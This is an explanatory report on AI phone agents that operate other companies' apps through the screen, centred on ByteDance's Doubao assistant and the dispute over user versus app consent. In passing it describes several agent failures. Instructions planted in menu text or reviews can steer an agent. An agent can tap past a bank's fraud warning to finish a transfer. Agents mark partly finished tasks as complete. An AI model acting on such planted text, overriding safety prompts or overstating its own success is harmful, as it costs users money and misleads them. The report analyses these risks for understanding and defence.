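# Unintended interactions of AI agents with third-party apps and services on phones

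## How an AI agent operates another company's app

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the same screens, buttons and text boxes that people use. On an Android phone, such an agent can open another company's food delivery or messaging app, look at the screen, and tap, swipe and type until it has done what its user asked. The company behind this target app doesn't have to do anything to support the agent. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes declared functions, which are operations that an app can offer directly to agents so they don't need to use the screen. But Ying, Shi and colleagues point out in *Coati* (2026) that most apps expose no programmable interface, so agents have to operate those apps through the screen.

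Agents also do things the user didn't ask for, such as ordering the wrong meal or texting the wrong person, because they misread a request, press the wrong button or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a message. Phone makers, app companies and researchers disagree about whose permission an agent needs to use an app: the user's alone, the app owner's as well, or that of the company that controls the operating system. Much of that dispute depends on how the agents work and where they go wrong.

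The current form of the technology is about three years old. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to an Android phone and had it use apps by looking at the screen and tapping, whereas assistants such as Siri call functions in the system's back end. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, tried 50 tasks in 10 apps, including Gmail, Google Maps and the shopping app Temu. On the 45 tasks with a clear result, the agent succeeded 73% of the time after exploring the apps by itself and 84% after watching people use them. By November 2026, Ying and colleagues had an agent, Coati, that completed 86.5% of AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks. Phone makers have also adopted the technology. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Honor's YOYO and Vivo's Blue Heart as assistants that came with the phone. *WeChat, Some Chinese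 Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) reports that a ZTE phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in went on sale to developers and industry professionals in December 2025. By March 2026, InfoQ (2026) had described an Android automation platform through which Google's Gemini assistant could "place a complex pizza order for their family members with particular tastes".

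### The loop

An agent operates an app in a loop. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that run on a computer connected to the phone, and agents on the phone itself work in much the same way. The user gives a request in ordinary language. The agent gets a screenshot from the phone, sometimes with a list of the buttons and text fields on the screen, and numbers each of these elements. It then sends the marked-up screenshot, the request and a history of its steps to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model outputs one action in a fixed format, such as tapping element 3 or typing a given word. The agent turns this output into a command, the phone carries it out, and the agent takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is complete, when the agent hits an unrecoverable error,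 or when it reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds.

An agent operates apps through a small set of actions. AppAgent had six: tap, long press, swipe, enter text, go back and exit. None is specific to one app, so the same agent can use a map app and a shopping app. However, a safety rule cannot distinguish "buy" from "cancel" by the name of the action, because both are taps, and the effect of a tap depends on what is under it at that moment.

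Wu and colleagues examined nine agents and found two styles, which differ in how much they leave to the model. Phone makers tend to favour fixed workflows, in which the model mostly works out what the user wants and a hand-written script does the rest. Research systems more often let the model choose every step, so they can attempt tasks that no programmer foresaw, but their behaviour is harder to predict.

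A careful agent checks whether each action worked. It can't rely on Android's report of success, which only means that the system accepted the operation, as Ying and colleagues explain. The agent also has to check whether it completed the task, and agents often judge this too leniently. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built DailyDroid, a set of 75 everyday tasks in 25 apps, and ran an agent on it 300 times. They checked the outcomes by hand because the agent's own check sometimes passed runs that it had only partly finished.

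In the fastest DailyDroid set-up, a step took 22.5 seconds on average, about half of it spent waiting for the model. The test used older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and an emulator on a laptop instead of a phone, so the figure may not be typical of 2026. Coati uses a smaller model for simple steps and cuts the median task time by 39%. Every design still has some delay between the agent's look at the screen and the arrival of its tap, so the agent always acts on an earlier state of the screen. This report calls that delay the observation-to-action gap.

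### Pixels, interface trees, or both

Most mobile agents rely mainly on screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite that spans phones, desktops and the web, explains that they do so because a screenshot is always available, whether or not an app's developers supplied a clean description of its interface. A screenshot also shows what a person would go by, such as layout, icons and photographs. But an agent that reads only pixels has to work out exactly where to tap, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that image-based agents often struggle to locate elements precisely. In the earlier *AppAgent* experiments, GPT-4 completed 2.2% of the tasks when it had to give raw screen coordinates, and 48.9% when it could pick from numbered elements. Developers have since trained models specifically to locate elements in screenshots, and screenshot-only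 agents now do far better.

The alternative is the interface tree, or accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that Android produces for screen readers and similar aids. *MobiBench* (2025) stores these trees as XML files, which list the elements on a screen, their properties and the actions each one allows. An order button, for example, appears as an entry with a label, a position and a note that it can be pressed, so the agent can select the entry instead of guessing where to tap. According to *Not an A11y* (2026), agent developers like the tree because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone.

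The tree does not always match the screen. It may be nearly empty for games, custom-drawn graphics and embedded web pages, and it can list elements that are hidden or off-screen. An agent that reads only the tree may therefore miss a visible button and read text that the user has not seen.

Many agents use both the tree of interface elements and screenshots. Coati reads the tree when it has enough labelled elements and turns to the screenshot when it doesn't. It is unclear how much the combination helps. DailyDroid compared the tree alone with the tree plus a screenshot on 75 tasks. With the screenshot, GPT-4o went from 20 completed tasks to 24 and o4-mini from 22 to 25, while the cost of the model calls rose about 25-fold. Each task was run only once, so a difference of three or four tasks could easily be luck. The experiment also limited how much screenshots could help, because the agent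 could only act on elements in the tree. When Instagram or Reddit exposed no usable element, the agent had nothing to press, even though the screenshot gave the model more information. Problems fetching the interface ended roughly a third of all runs.

Published scores seem to favour using both screenshots and the tree, but the systems compared run on different models, which alone can change a score considerably. *PriMobiBench* lists Mobile-Agent-v3, which takes only screenshots, at 73.3% on AndroidWorld, and mobile-use, which adds the tree, at 84.5%. It also lists the agent FinalRun at 76.7% with GPT-5, while Ying and colleagues got about 59% from FinalRun with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

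### What Android keeps apart

Android was not designed for AI agents to operate other companies' apps. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that the system gives every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps those processes apart. By default, apps cannot interact with one another. If a flashlight app tries to read a banking app's data, the kernel blocks it. To share a file, an app has to offer it through a channel meant for sharing.

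Permissions give apps controlled access to restricted data and actions, and Google's *Permissions on Android* groups them by how much they expose. Android grants minor permissions automatically when the user installs an app. To use location, contacts or the microphone, an app must ask in a dialog while it runs. Especially powerful permissions, such as drawing over other apps, have their own page in the settings. Signature permissions go only to apps that share a cryptographic signature with the operating system or with the app that defined the permission. The scheme is based on data minimization, the principle that an app should access only the data that the user's current task requires.

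A GUI agent gets around these barriers without disabling them, by reading and tapping the screen as the phone's owner would. The sandbox protects an app's files and memory but does little to protect what the app shows on the screen, because its design assumes that the owner is the one looking. The agent cannot open the file in which a food app stores the user's address, but it can read the address at checkout. An agent without permission to read contacts can still open the contacts app and scroll through the list. An app that would reject a command from another app will usually accept a tap from the agent, because the owner also controls the app by tapping.

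An agent that works through the screen needs no deep integration with the system, which Zhang and colleagues at Tencent saw as a gain for security and privacy. They had a point about the system's internals, but access to the screen isn't divided by kind of data, as permissions are. An agent that can see messages on the screen can generally see a bank balance there too.

### Three routes to control

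To read and tap in other apps, an agent needs powers that Android withholds from ordinary ones. There are three ways to get them.

The phone's maker can build the agent in, which requires almost no effort from the user. Under the Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules, privileged permissions may go only to apps that the maker has preinstalled in a protected part of the system and explicitly listed, so apps from a store cannot obtain them. A preloaded assistant with these permissions can read the screen, launch apps and inject touches at the level of the operating system, which Wu and colleagues describe as fast and very close to real user behaviour. It may also reach the maker's unpublished internal interfaces. The exact powers depend on the maker. The Doubao assistant holds a system permission to inject input events, while the framework in Google's *Android Computer Control* confines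 a preloaded assistant to selected apps on a separate virtual display.

An independent developer can use an accessibility service instead. This Android feature for disabled users lets one app read and operate the screens of others, and Android starts it only after the user has switched it on in the settings. According to Google's *AccessibilityService* developer reference, the app can then retrieve the content of open windows as a tree, perform taps and swipes, go back or home, open the notifications and lock the screen. It can also take screenshots, except of windows that an app has marked as secure. Coati works this way but leaves permission and installation dialogs to the user.

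Google restricts how agents can use Android's accessibility services. The same page reserves these services for helping people with disabilities. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* bars apps in its Play store from using them to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Fixed scripts and verified accessibility tools are still allowed, but a general voice assistant does not qualify as an accessibility tool just because it helps some disabled users. The rule took effect on January 28, 2026, and Google's *Preview* justifies it on the grounds that such apps can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The ban seems to cover agents like Coati. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, also removes access to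 the accessibility service in Android 17 from every app without the accessibility-tool label.

The remaining method uses a computer connected to the phone. Android Debug Bridge (ADB) is a developer tool that gives the computer a command line on the phone. According to Google's *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, the computer can install apps, copy files in both directions, and start or force-stop apps. An agent on the computer uses the same connection to fetch screenshots and send taps and text. The user first has to uncover a hidden menu of developer options, turn on debugging over USB or Wi-Fi, and approve the connection on the phone. Most research agents use this method, but Ying and colleagues consider it too difficult for ordinary users. It also gives an agent far more access than it needs for a task such as ordering dinner. When they tested a rival agent, Artemis, it completed 77.6% of the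 AndroidWorld benchmark with accessibility access alone and 76.5% with ADB allowed, so the extra access did not improve its score.

Some agents combine these routes. Wu and colleagues examined four commercial agents, whose names they withheld. All four used an accessibility service, and two also injected touches through the system.

### Where unintended interactions come from

An unintended interaction is an action in an app or service that the user did not ask for and would not have approved, whatever its cause. Closing an advertisement that covers the menu doesn't count, because nearly everybody would approve of it even though nobody asks for it. Simply failing to finish a task doesn't count either. When DailyDroid's agent had to email some photos, it often never pressed the final send button, which left things mostly unchanged. It also confused the last name and phone number fields while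 creating a contact. An agent that saves such a contact, however, has changed something, and the user may not find out until they try to call. The definition can be hard to apply because an observer often has to guess whether the user would have approved.

The causes fall into five groups, according to where the trouble starts.

An unintended interaction can start with an unclear request from the user. People leave out what they think is obvious, and an agent that doesn't ask has to guess. Benchmarks hardly capture this because their tasks are meant to be clear. DailyDroid attributed just one failure in 75 to an impossible or ambiguous task in each of its four set-ups, but that rate probably reflects how the test was written more than how people make requests.

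The agent can also make mistakes when the request is clear and the screen is readable. DailyDroid's agent could not set a 25-minute timer because the model kept choosing the 5 before the 2. Better models make fewer such mistakes. Given only the tree, GPT-4o failed 10 of the 75 tasks because it made wrong predictions about a screen it had understood, and o4-mini failed 7 for the same reason. With screenshots added, GPT-4o failed 7 this way and o4-mini failed 3.

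Sometimes the model makes a correct decision, but the screen changes before the tap arrives, as when a list finishes loading or a pop-up appears. Using the tree doesn't prevent this. Google warns developers that an entry in it may be outdated, since a window's content can change at any time.

The model receives the user's request as ordinary language, along with notifications, web pages, calendar entries and messages that strangers may have written. *Not an A11y* treats whether an agent can tell the request from this other text as the key question. Environmental injection means placing instructions in such content in the hope that an agent will mistake them for its user's.

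The last cause is interference by another app on the same phone, which may cover part of the screen or bring itself to the front. This can be harmless in intent, as when a call comes in. But a hostile app can also use the permission to draw over other apps, which has many legitimate uses, to interfere with the agent's use of the target app.

The groups overlap somewhat. A pop-up from another app, for instance, also changes the screen. Sorting the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. Asking the user a clarifying question won't stop the agent from tapping in the wrong place.

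### One food order

Food orders are a common example for these products. Google's developer guide describes an assistant ordering tea from a café, and InfoQ's report describes one ordering pizzas for a family. Suppose a user tells an agent to order two margherita pizzas and a salad from the usual place for seven o'clock.

The first problem can arise before the agent changes anything in the app, because the request is unclear. The delivery app's order history shows two pizzerias, each with several past orders, and "seven o'clock" could mean at the door or ready for pickup. The agent can ask the user, or it can pick the restaurant used more recently and continue.

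Suppose an agent ordering a margherita takes a screenshot of the restaurant list, and the model correctly decides to tap the third entry. While the model is working, a promotional banner loads at the top and pushes the list down by one row, so the tap opens the restaurant that used to be second. A good agent will notice the mistake on the next screenshot and go back, but it may not notice if the wrong restaurant is also a pizzeria with margheritas on the menu.

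The text on the restaurant's page comes from people other than the user. The restaurant supplied the descriptions, and customers supplied the reviews. Most of this text is harmless, and the agent needs some of it to find the right dish. But someone could have added a line to steer agents towards a more expensive item, and the model receives that line together with the menu.

The agent can also get quantities wrong. It adds a margherita, plans to raise the quantity to two, but moves on to the salad with the quantity still at one. This is the agent's own error, since no one interfered and the screen did not shift. Ying and colleagues describe the same kind of error, in which an order was for two copies when the task called for three. Coati therefore checks the required values an extra time before it presses a button such as submit or pay.

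When an agent tries to correct the delivery address at checkout, a window from another app may appear on top. The window could be a reminder or something harmful. Either way, the agent's tap lands on that window instead of the checkout page, and the old address remains.

The last step is payment. Many designs include a hand-over here, in which the agent returns control to the user, and Google's guide suggests one for confirming transactions. The user sees a total, an address and perhaps a short list of dishes, and has one chance to spot a mistake such as a missing pizza. The agent may also have accepted marketing messages or replaced the default address earlier, and a payment screen doesn't normally list those changes.

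## The view that the user's permission is enough

Some people think an agent needs only its user's permission, because they see it as a tool. The user owns the phone, holds the account and may already order food or read messages in the app. The user may also hand the phone to a friend and ask them to place an order, and on this view, software may do the same. The food company still gets the same order from the same customer for the same address, so, they argue, it has no right to choose who or what places it.

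The argument relies on the agent doing only what its user could do by hand. An agent that works through the screen faces the same login page, spending limit and password prompt as its user, and it can't get into an account that the user can't, unlike software that breaks into a company's servers. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, sketches the reasoning that the data belongs to the phone's owner, who has already told the agent to act on it, so perhaps nobody else needs to agree.

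*豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026), an article in the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, quotes five Chinese legal scholars who hold some version of this view and none who rejects it. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University argues for "single user authorization", because requiring the app's permission as well would restrict everyday use and make agents much more expensive to develop. Shi Daxiao of Fudan University calls the agent a "digital double" that carries out its user's will. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University says the user is responsible for the consequences as long as the agent has carried out the instruction accurately.

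### What consumers stand to gain

At a Fudan seminar in 2026, Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences argued that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing prices, checking goods and picking between them, as well as the final purchase. Qu said people shouldn't lose the right to choose a helper for this work just because the helper is an AI (宁, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外*).

A veto for app companies would hurt customers most when they compare prices. The shopping app Taobao gains little from showing a customer that its rival JD.com sells the same kettle for less, so it has a reason to refuse an agent that checks both. An agent could compare the full price for every purchase, whereas few customers will find the same model in both apps, add the delivery charge and subtract the coupons by hand just to buy a kettle.

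An agent can also spare its user advertisements and tedious steps. It still has to get past the full-screen ad that appears when an app opens, but the user doesn't have to watch it. This saves attention more than time, since agents can be slow. Some people clearly like it anyway. When ZTE's first phone with the Doubao assistant stopped operating other companies' apps in September 2026, several owners complained that they had got used to ordering taxis and takeaways through the AI and were no longer used to doing it by hand, according to 闫. These owners are not typical users, however, because they had bought an experimental phone for its assistant.

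People who find touchscreens hard to use may have the most to gain from agents. Someone with a tremor or poor eyesight can already use Android's accessibility services to press buttons one at a time. With an agent, they could say where they want to go and have the agent order the taxi. If a person can't use an app's screen unaided, an app that blocks the agent may also turn away the customer. The public argument over the Doubao phone, however, has mostly been about convenience. Users who have trouble reading the screen also face a particular risk, because they can't easily check what the agent did.

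### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave this view its best-known test on December 1, 2025, when it released a preview of the Doubao Phone Assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153. Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) described the phone as a limited-release engineering sample sold in small quantities for 3,499 yuan ($493), though 闫 puts initial sales in the tens of thousands.

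In ByteDance's demonstration video, the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) lists the outside apps it could operate: Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo for shopping, Dianping and Xiaohongshu for restaurants and lifestyle tips, and Trip.com for travel. According to China Daily (2025), users could also have it answer WeChat messages and play small games by voice command.

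The system permission behind this is INJECT_EVENTS. The developer tutorial *android input命令模拟事件以及事件注入实现并使用内置应用的方式解决权限问题* reproduces Android's definition, under which an app may inject key presses and touches into the event stream and "deliver them to ANY window". An ordinary app can inject touches only into its own windows. With INJECT_EVENTS, the assistant can add a tap to the same stream that carries the user's taps, and Android passes it to whichever app is at that spot on the screen. Sacks reports that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's.

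INJECT_EVENTS covers only input, though press accounts often say it also allows reading the screen. The developer article *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT* explains that the M153 assistant has a separate permission for capturing the screen, CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT. The difference matters for consent, because a user might be happy to let an assistant look at a bank's app and explain a charge, but not to let it press anything there.

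INJECT_EVENTS is a system permission, so ZTE had to grant it, and the M153's owner only decides whether to use the assistant. Caixin reports that most of the phone makers ByteDance approached declined to give it such deep access. ByteDance went ahead without the app companies' consent, but even on this phone it needed the phone maker's permission as well as the user's.

### How ByteDance defended it

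Within days, WeChat and several banking apps were blocking the assistant, and critics were accusing ByteDance of hacking. The Doubao team responded on the social network Weibo on December 3. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, report that the team acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission but insisted that the assistant uses it only with the user's explicit consent. The team also promised that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and that ByteDance would neither store screen content in the cloud nor train models on it. A summary in DoNews' *豆包手机助手* adds that the user has to start the simulated tapping and can interrupt it.

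Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's video app Douyin, argued that the phone's owner authorizes what an AI assistant does, so it has nothing to do with intrusion or hacking (心月, 2025, *字节跳动李亮:AI手机助手的本质是机主授权*). Li gave the example of a taxi ride, for which the assistant needs the phone's location, a taxi app, a map, traffic data and a means of payment, all with the owner's authorization. Navigation apps need the user's location and voice chat needs the microphone, and in Li's view there is no invasion of privacy if the user allows it.

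ByteDance also published a privacy whitepaper, which Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates into English. In it, the company commits to informed consent, data minimization and user control, and it names six kinds of high-risk operation for which the assistant must ask the user a second time:

- changes to permissions and privacy settings
- financial operations and other transactions
- control of the system and device
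- operations with legal or compliance requirements
- high-risk actions that the user can't reverse
- the processing of health and medical data

These accounts aren't entirely consistent. The Weibo statement ruled out payments, while the whitepaper allows financial operations after a second confirmation and Li's taxi ride includes payment. Perhaps the assistant fills in the order and the user pays, but a buyer could not have been sure from ByteDance's descriptions where the assistant would stop.

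On December 5, ByteDance restricted the assistant's use for collecting points and rewards in apps, limited it further in banking and payment apps, and suspended it in some competitive games to keep them fair, according to China Daily. The company still asked the industry not to adopt blanket rules that would deny users their legitimate right to use AI.

### Why defenders distrust the apps

The companies that objected to the Doubao phone mostly gave security as their reason. People who think the user's permission is enough tend to suspect a commercial motive. A free app earns money from advertising and from the time people spend in it. If an agent opens the app, goes straight to the product the user wants and leaves, no person sees the ads. If people start their shopping by asking an assistant, the assistant's maker also gains influence over which shop they see first.

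Lawyers and researchers who follow the industry share the suspicion. 宁 reports that Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, who both spoke at the Fudan seminar, think platforms block outside agents mainly out of commercial interest and that security and fraud prevention are often just the public explanation. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security firm Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that internet companies see user data as their lifeline and are reluctant to give others such powerful access.

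The list of apps that have refused the assistant gives the suspicion some support. ByteDance introduced an opt-out procedure for developers in September 2026, and 李 (2026) reports in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* that 151 apps had used it by October 14. Of these, 65 belong to Tencent and its associates and 23 to Alibaba and its associates. Both companies are major rivals of ByteDance. The list also includes DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI chatbots that compete with Doubao. An agent that types questions into a chatbot is much less dangerous than one that operates a bank account. But the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is also on the list, and a bank doesn't depend on advertising revenue. 杨 (2026) thinks, in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*, that security and control of traffic both explain the refusals, which seems about right.

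A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. ByteDance also has money at stake, because it runs a shopping business on Douyin, and Sacks mentions a proposal that would stop Doubao from steering users there. The threat to advertising doesn't clearly help the defenders' case either. Yang Zijiang, whom 韩 (2025) interviewed for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, also thinks that assistants take traffic from apps and disrupt their advertising, but concludes that assistants are free-riding on other companies' work and therefore need those companies' permission.

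### Agreeing to a task is not agreeing to every step

The user's permission doesn't cover the agent's mistakes. Someone who asks an agent for two margherita pizzas hasn't agreed to order from the wrong restaurant, change their default address or subscribe to marketing messages. They could have done each of these by hand, but that doesn't show that they wanted them done.

The friend with the borrowed phone has the same problem, but a friend will usually ask which pizzeria is the usual one. Unlike a keyboard, which never picks the restaurant, an agent makes many of the choices itself, and the user learns of them afterwards or not at all. Huang's argument therefore depends heavily on the condition that the agent must carry out the instruction accurately. There is little to object to when it does, but unintended interactions are the cases where it doesn't, and the restaurant that cooked the wrong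 meal may then have to deal with the complaint.

Requiring approval for every tap would solve this, but the agent would then save the user little work. The legal scholar Wang Yuan, whose work Sacks discusses, warns that too many pop-ups get in the user's way and stop working as a safeguard. At the Fudan seminar, the lawyer Chi Cheng suggested sorting tasks by risk. The agent would do tasks such as booking tickets or looking up information by itself, while the user would do, or at least separately confirm, anything that disposes of assets or changes their legal status. ByteDance's six categories follow a similar idea.

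Sorting actions by risk is sensible, but a mistake can make a low-risk action harmful. The message "I'm running late" is harmless when sent to a friend, but it can do harm if it goes to a customer instead. A second confirmation also depends on the agent recognizing what it is about to do. If the screen has shifted and the agent is about to tap the wrong button without realizing it, it won't ask.

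Some phones have not asked for the permission on which the argument depends, and defenders of the user's right to decide should object to that as much as anyone. Sacks describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six smartphones with AI agents and found that the agents used accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen and operate apps without notifying the user. Some phones turned the access off after the task, but others enabled it to order a taxi and left it on.

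### Consent for other people

A phone's owner can accept risks to their own data, such as the bank balances that some Doubao users found visible on their other devices, but they can't accept risks on behalf of the people who write to them. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the restaurant that a friend recommended last week. The agent opens the chat and scrolls up, past the friend's account of a divorce and a photo of someone's child. When a task involves planning, the Doubao assistant uploads an image of the screen at each step to ByteDance's cloud. Sacks cites an industry expert who says that the company processes the image without storing it or using it for training. Li claims that there is no invasion of privacy if the user allows it, but the friend agreed to none of this and may not know that the user has an agent.

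Defenders can reply that people have always shown messages to others. The friend who wrote the message took that risk, and an executive's secretary reads the mail without asking every sender. That's a fair point, and it would be absurd to require consent from everyone in a group chat before an agent could look up a restaurant. But someone who shows a message to another person usually chooses which message to show and to whom, while an agent routinely takes in whatever is on the screen and may pass it to a company.

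ByteDance seems to have accepted a version of this objection when it suspended the assistant's use in competitive games. A player who wants the assistant to play for them has given permission and could play by hand, but their opponents signed up to play against people.

ByteDance has since moved further from the view it defended in December 2025. Under the procedure it introduced in September 2026, a developer can refuse the assistant altogether or forbid particular actions, such as deleting or publishing. If a developer does not respond, ByteDance gradually opens the app to the assistant according to risk. The assistant therefore won't order from Taobao for an M153 owner, even with the owner's permission.

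## The view that the app must agree as well

Many app companies hold that an agent needs their consent as well as the user's, a rule that Chinese commentators call dual authorization. Their case is strongest in banking. When a customer sends money through its app, a bank can check the phone and the login, but it can't see who is tapping. An agent's taps look much like the customer's, and so can taps produced by malicious software that has taken over the phone.

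Some fraud checks also depend on a person looking at the screen. Suppose a caller posing as a police officer has persuaded a customer to transfer 20,000 yuan. The bank's app may ask whether the customer knows the recipient, to make them stop and think. An agent told to make the transfer may press "continue" because it has to get past the question to finish the task. If the money disappears, the customer, who never saw the question, will probably complain to the bank.

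It isn't clear who should pay in such a case. According to *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (CCTV News, 2026), the app companies' first worry is that nobody has settled who is responsible if an authorized agent picks up a virus or leaks private data. The user's permission doesn't settle it, since a user can't accept a loss on the bank's behalf. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, raised similar concerns about errors and accountability, and was surprised that ZTE had given the Doubao assistant such deep access without the app developers' consent.

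ByteDance can answer that its assistant leaves payments to the user. But the bank has to take ByteDance's word for that, because the assistant's permission to inject taps covers every window on the phone. A bank that refuses all agents can at least treat any sign of automation as suspicious, without having to tell helpful software from software used by thieves.

### The blocking of December 2025

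The Doubao phone set off such controls within days of its release on December 1, 2025. According to Lv and colleagues, several owners reported that WeChat had logged them out after the assistant tried to run it, with a message that their login environment was abnormal. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed warnings asking users to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that the users might have triggered its existing security controls.

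Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* reports that by December 6 several Alibaba apps, including the shopping app Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, were also blocking logins from the phone, even when the owner opened the apps by hand. According to Sacks, Alibaba's payment affiliate Alipay blocked the phone too.

These details complicate the claim that app companies can't detect an agent, since they evidently detected something. Most likely, their controls recognized the phone or some of its software without distinguishing the user's taps from the agent's. That would explain both the message about the login environment and the failed logins by hand. Blocking agents this way is crude because it also blocks customers who want to shop on Taobao without AI. Zheng Senwen, a senior engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, told CCTV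 News that platforms often lump user-authorized agents together with malicious cheating tools.

ByteDance gave way quickly, removing the assistant's ability to control WeChat altogether and saying it was working with developers to avoid indiscriminate bans (Tech Edition, 2025). It presented the wider limits of December 5 as a way to curb misuse, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025). Not every company had objected by then. Meituan's food delivery app still worked with the assistant on December 8, according to Tech Edition.

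The retreat calmed the dispute but didn't establish a general rule. ByteDance alone decided which apps its assistant would try to operate, and app companies had no formal way to object, so most relied on their risk controls. GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) points out that users couldn't tell why the assistant worked in one app and failed in another.

### How ByteDance asks for permission

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on September 14, 2026, with the ability to operate apps now only a beta feature. It also introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules under which an app's developer can tell ByteDance whether, and how far, the assistant may operate the app. ByteDance opened a 30-day consultation on the rules the same day. The first phone to carry the consumer version, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later.

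According to 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议*, a developer can file a declaration through SAEP or answer an email from ByteDance, with the same effect. The developer can allow the assistant, block it from the whole app, or forbid particular actions, such as changing content, publishing, deleting, or claiming rewards for daily check-ins and prize draws. 董 (2026), in *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*, adds screenshots and simulated input to the actions that a developer can forbid. The settings can also differ from page to page, so a restaurant app could let the assistant read the menu and fill the basket but not post a review.

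During the 30-day consultation, the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps, and other companies' apps whose developers had explicitly agreed. Since October 14, ByteDance has been free to let the assistant operate apps whose developers haven't responded, starting with those it considers less risky. Developers can still refuse, and 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) reports that ByteDance promises to respond to late refusals within three working days and to update its public list every Wednesday. A small developer who overlooked the email may first learn of the rule when a customer complains about an order that the assistant got wrong.

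The default drew criticism. A commentary in 虎嗅网, *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), compares ByteDance to a man who announces that he'll walk into any house whose door isn't locked. It notes that the new assistant still has the same system-level permission as the old one, so a refusal works only because ByteDance chooses to honour it. In *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), Zhang Ying doubts that silence can legally count as consent.

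But asking every developer in advance would be a huge task. Zheng points out that there are millions of phone apps and that a standard declaration makes negotiation much easier. It also lets the parties argue before something goes wrong. CCTV News compares SAEP to the robots protocol, which websites use to tell search engines what they may copy. Like SAEP, that protocol treats silence as permission, and it has been in use for decades. But the comparison is limited, because a search engine's crawler mostly copies public pages, while an agent acts inside a customer's account, where it can place orders and delete things.

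### Security or business?

Tencent, Alibaba, the video company Kuaishou, Meituan and their associates account for 113 of the 151 refusals in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. Other outlets counted 153 or 155, partly because ByteDance updated its list during October 14. All four companies compete with ByteDance, which may have motivated their refusals, but big companies also have many apps and enough lawyers to review ByteDance's emails. Small developers who dislike the assistant may not have replied.

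The list doesn't give reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from the type of app. 吕 (2026) does this in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* and finds a plausible worry for nearly every group.

Security is most plausible as a reason for refusal in the case of the banks. China Merchants Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) both refused, and ByteDance seems to accept that the app must agree where money is concerned. 虎嗅网 describes a recent security standard from a group including ICBC, the card network UnionPay, Tencent Cloud and ByteDance's own cloud business, Volcano Engine. The standard forbids agents from reading or operating the screen of a financial app without the financial institution's authorization. This rule is hard to reconcile with SAEP's treatment of silence, unless ByteDance considers the apps of banks that have said nothing too risky and keeps them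 closed to agents.

Security could also explain some of the less obvious refusals. Ezviz, which makes home security cameras, refused for seven apps. It has no obvious rivalry with ByteDance, but an agent in a camera app could see into someone's living room. China's three big telecom operators also refused, and a phone number often gives access to a person's other accounts.

Games are a separate case because the risk there is mainly to other players. 吕 notes that Tencent's game division bans all unauthorized third-party software.

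The AI companies' refusals look commercial. DeepSeek and Kimi have a lot to lose if people reach them only through Doubao. Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Kuaishou's video generator Kling are also on the list. These companies may also have other business reasons, such as the cost of automated questions or the risk of a rival collecting their models' answers.

Shopping and messaging apps are the hardest to judge because their commercial and security motives are both strong. Taobao handles payments and refunds, and it also earns money when people browse. WeChat holds private conversations, and an agent that sends a message to the wrong person can do real harm. Many Chinese users also spend much of their day on WeChat. Sacks finds no consensus in China on whether the dispute is mainly about commercial power or about security and privacy.

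According to Sacks, users reported weeks before the Doubao phone appeared that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting WeChat calls. If so, Tencent doesn't object only to ByteDance. WeChat also applies a version of dual authorization to its own agent, Xiaowei. Zhang explains that Xiaowei needs consent first from a developer and then from the user, and that WeChat decided not to let it post to a user's feed or send bulk messages.

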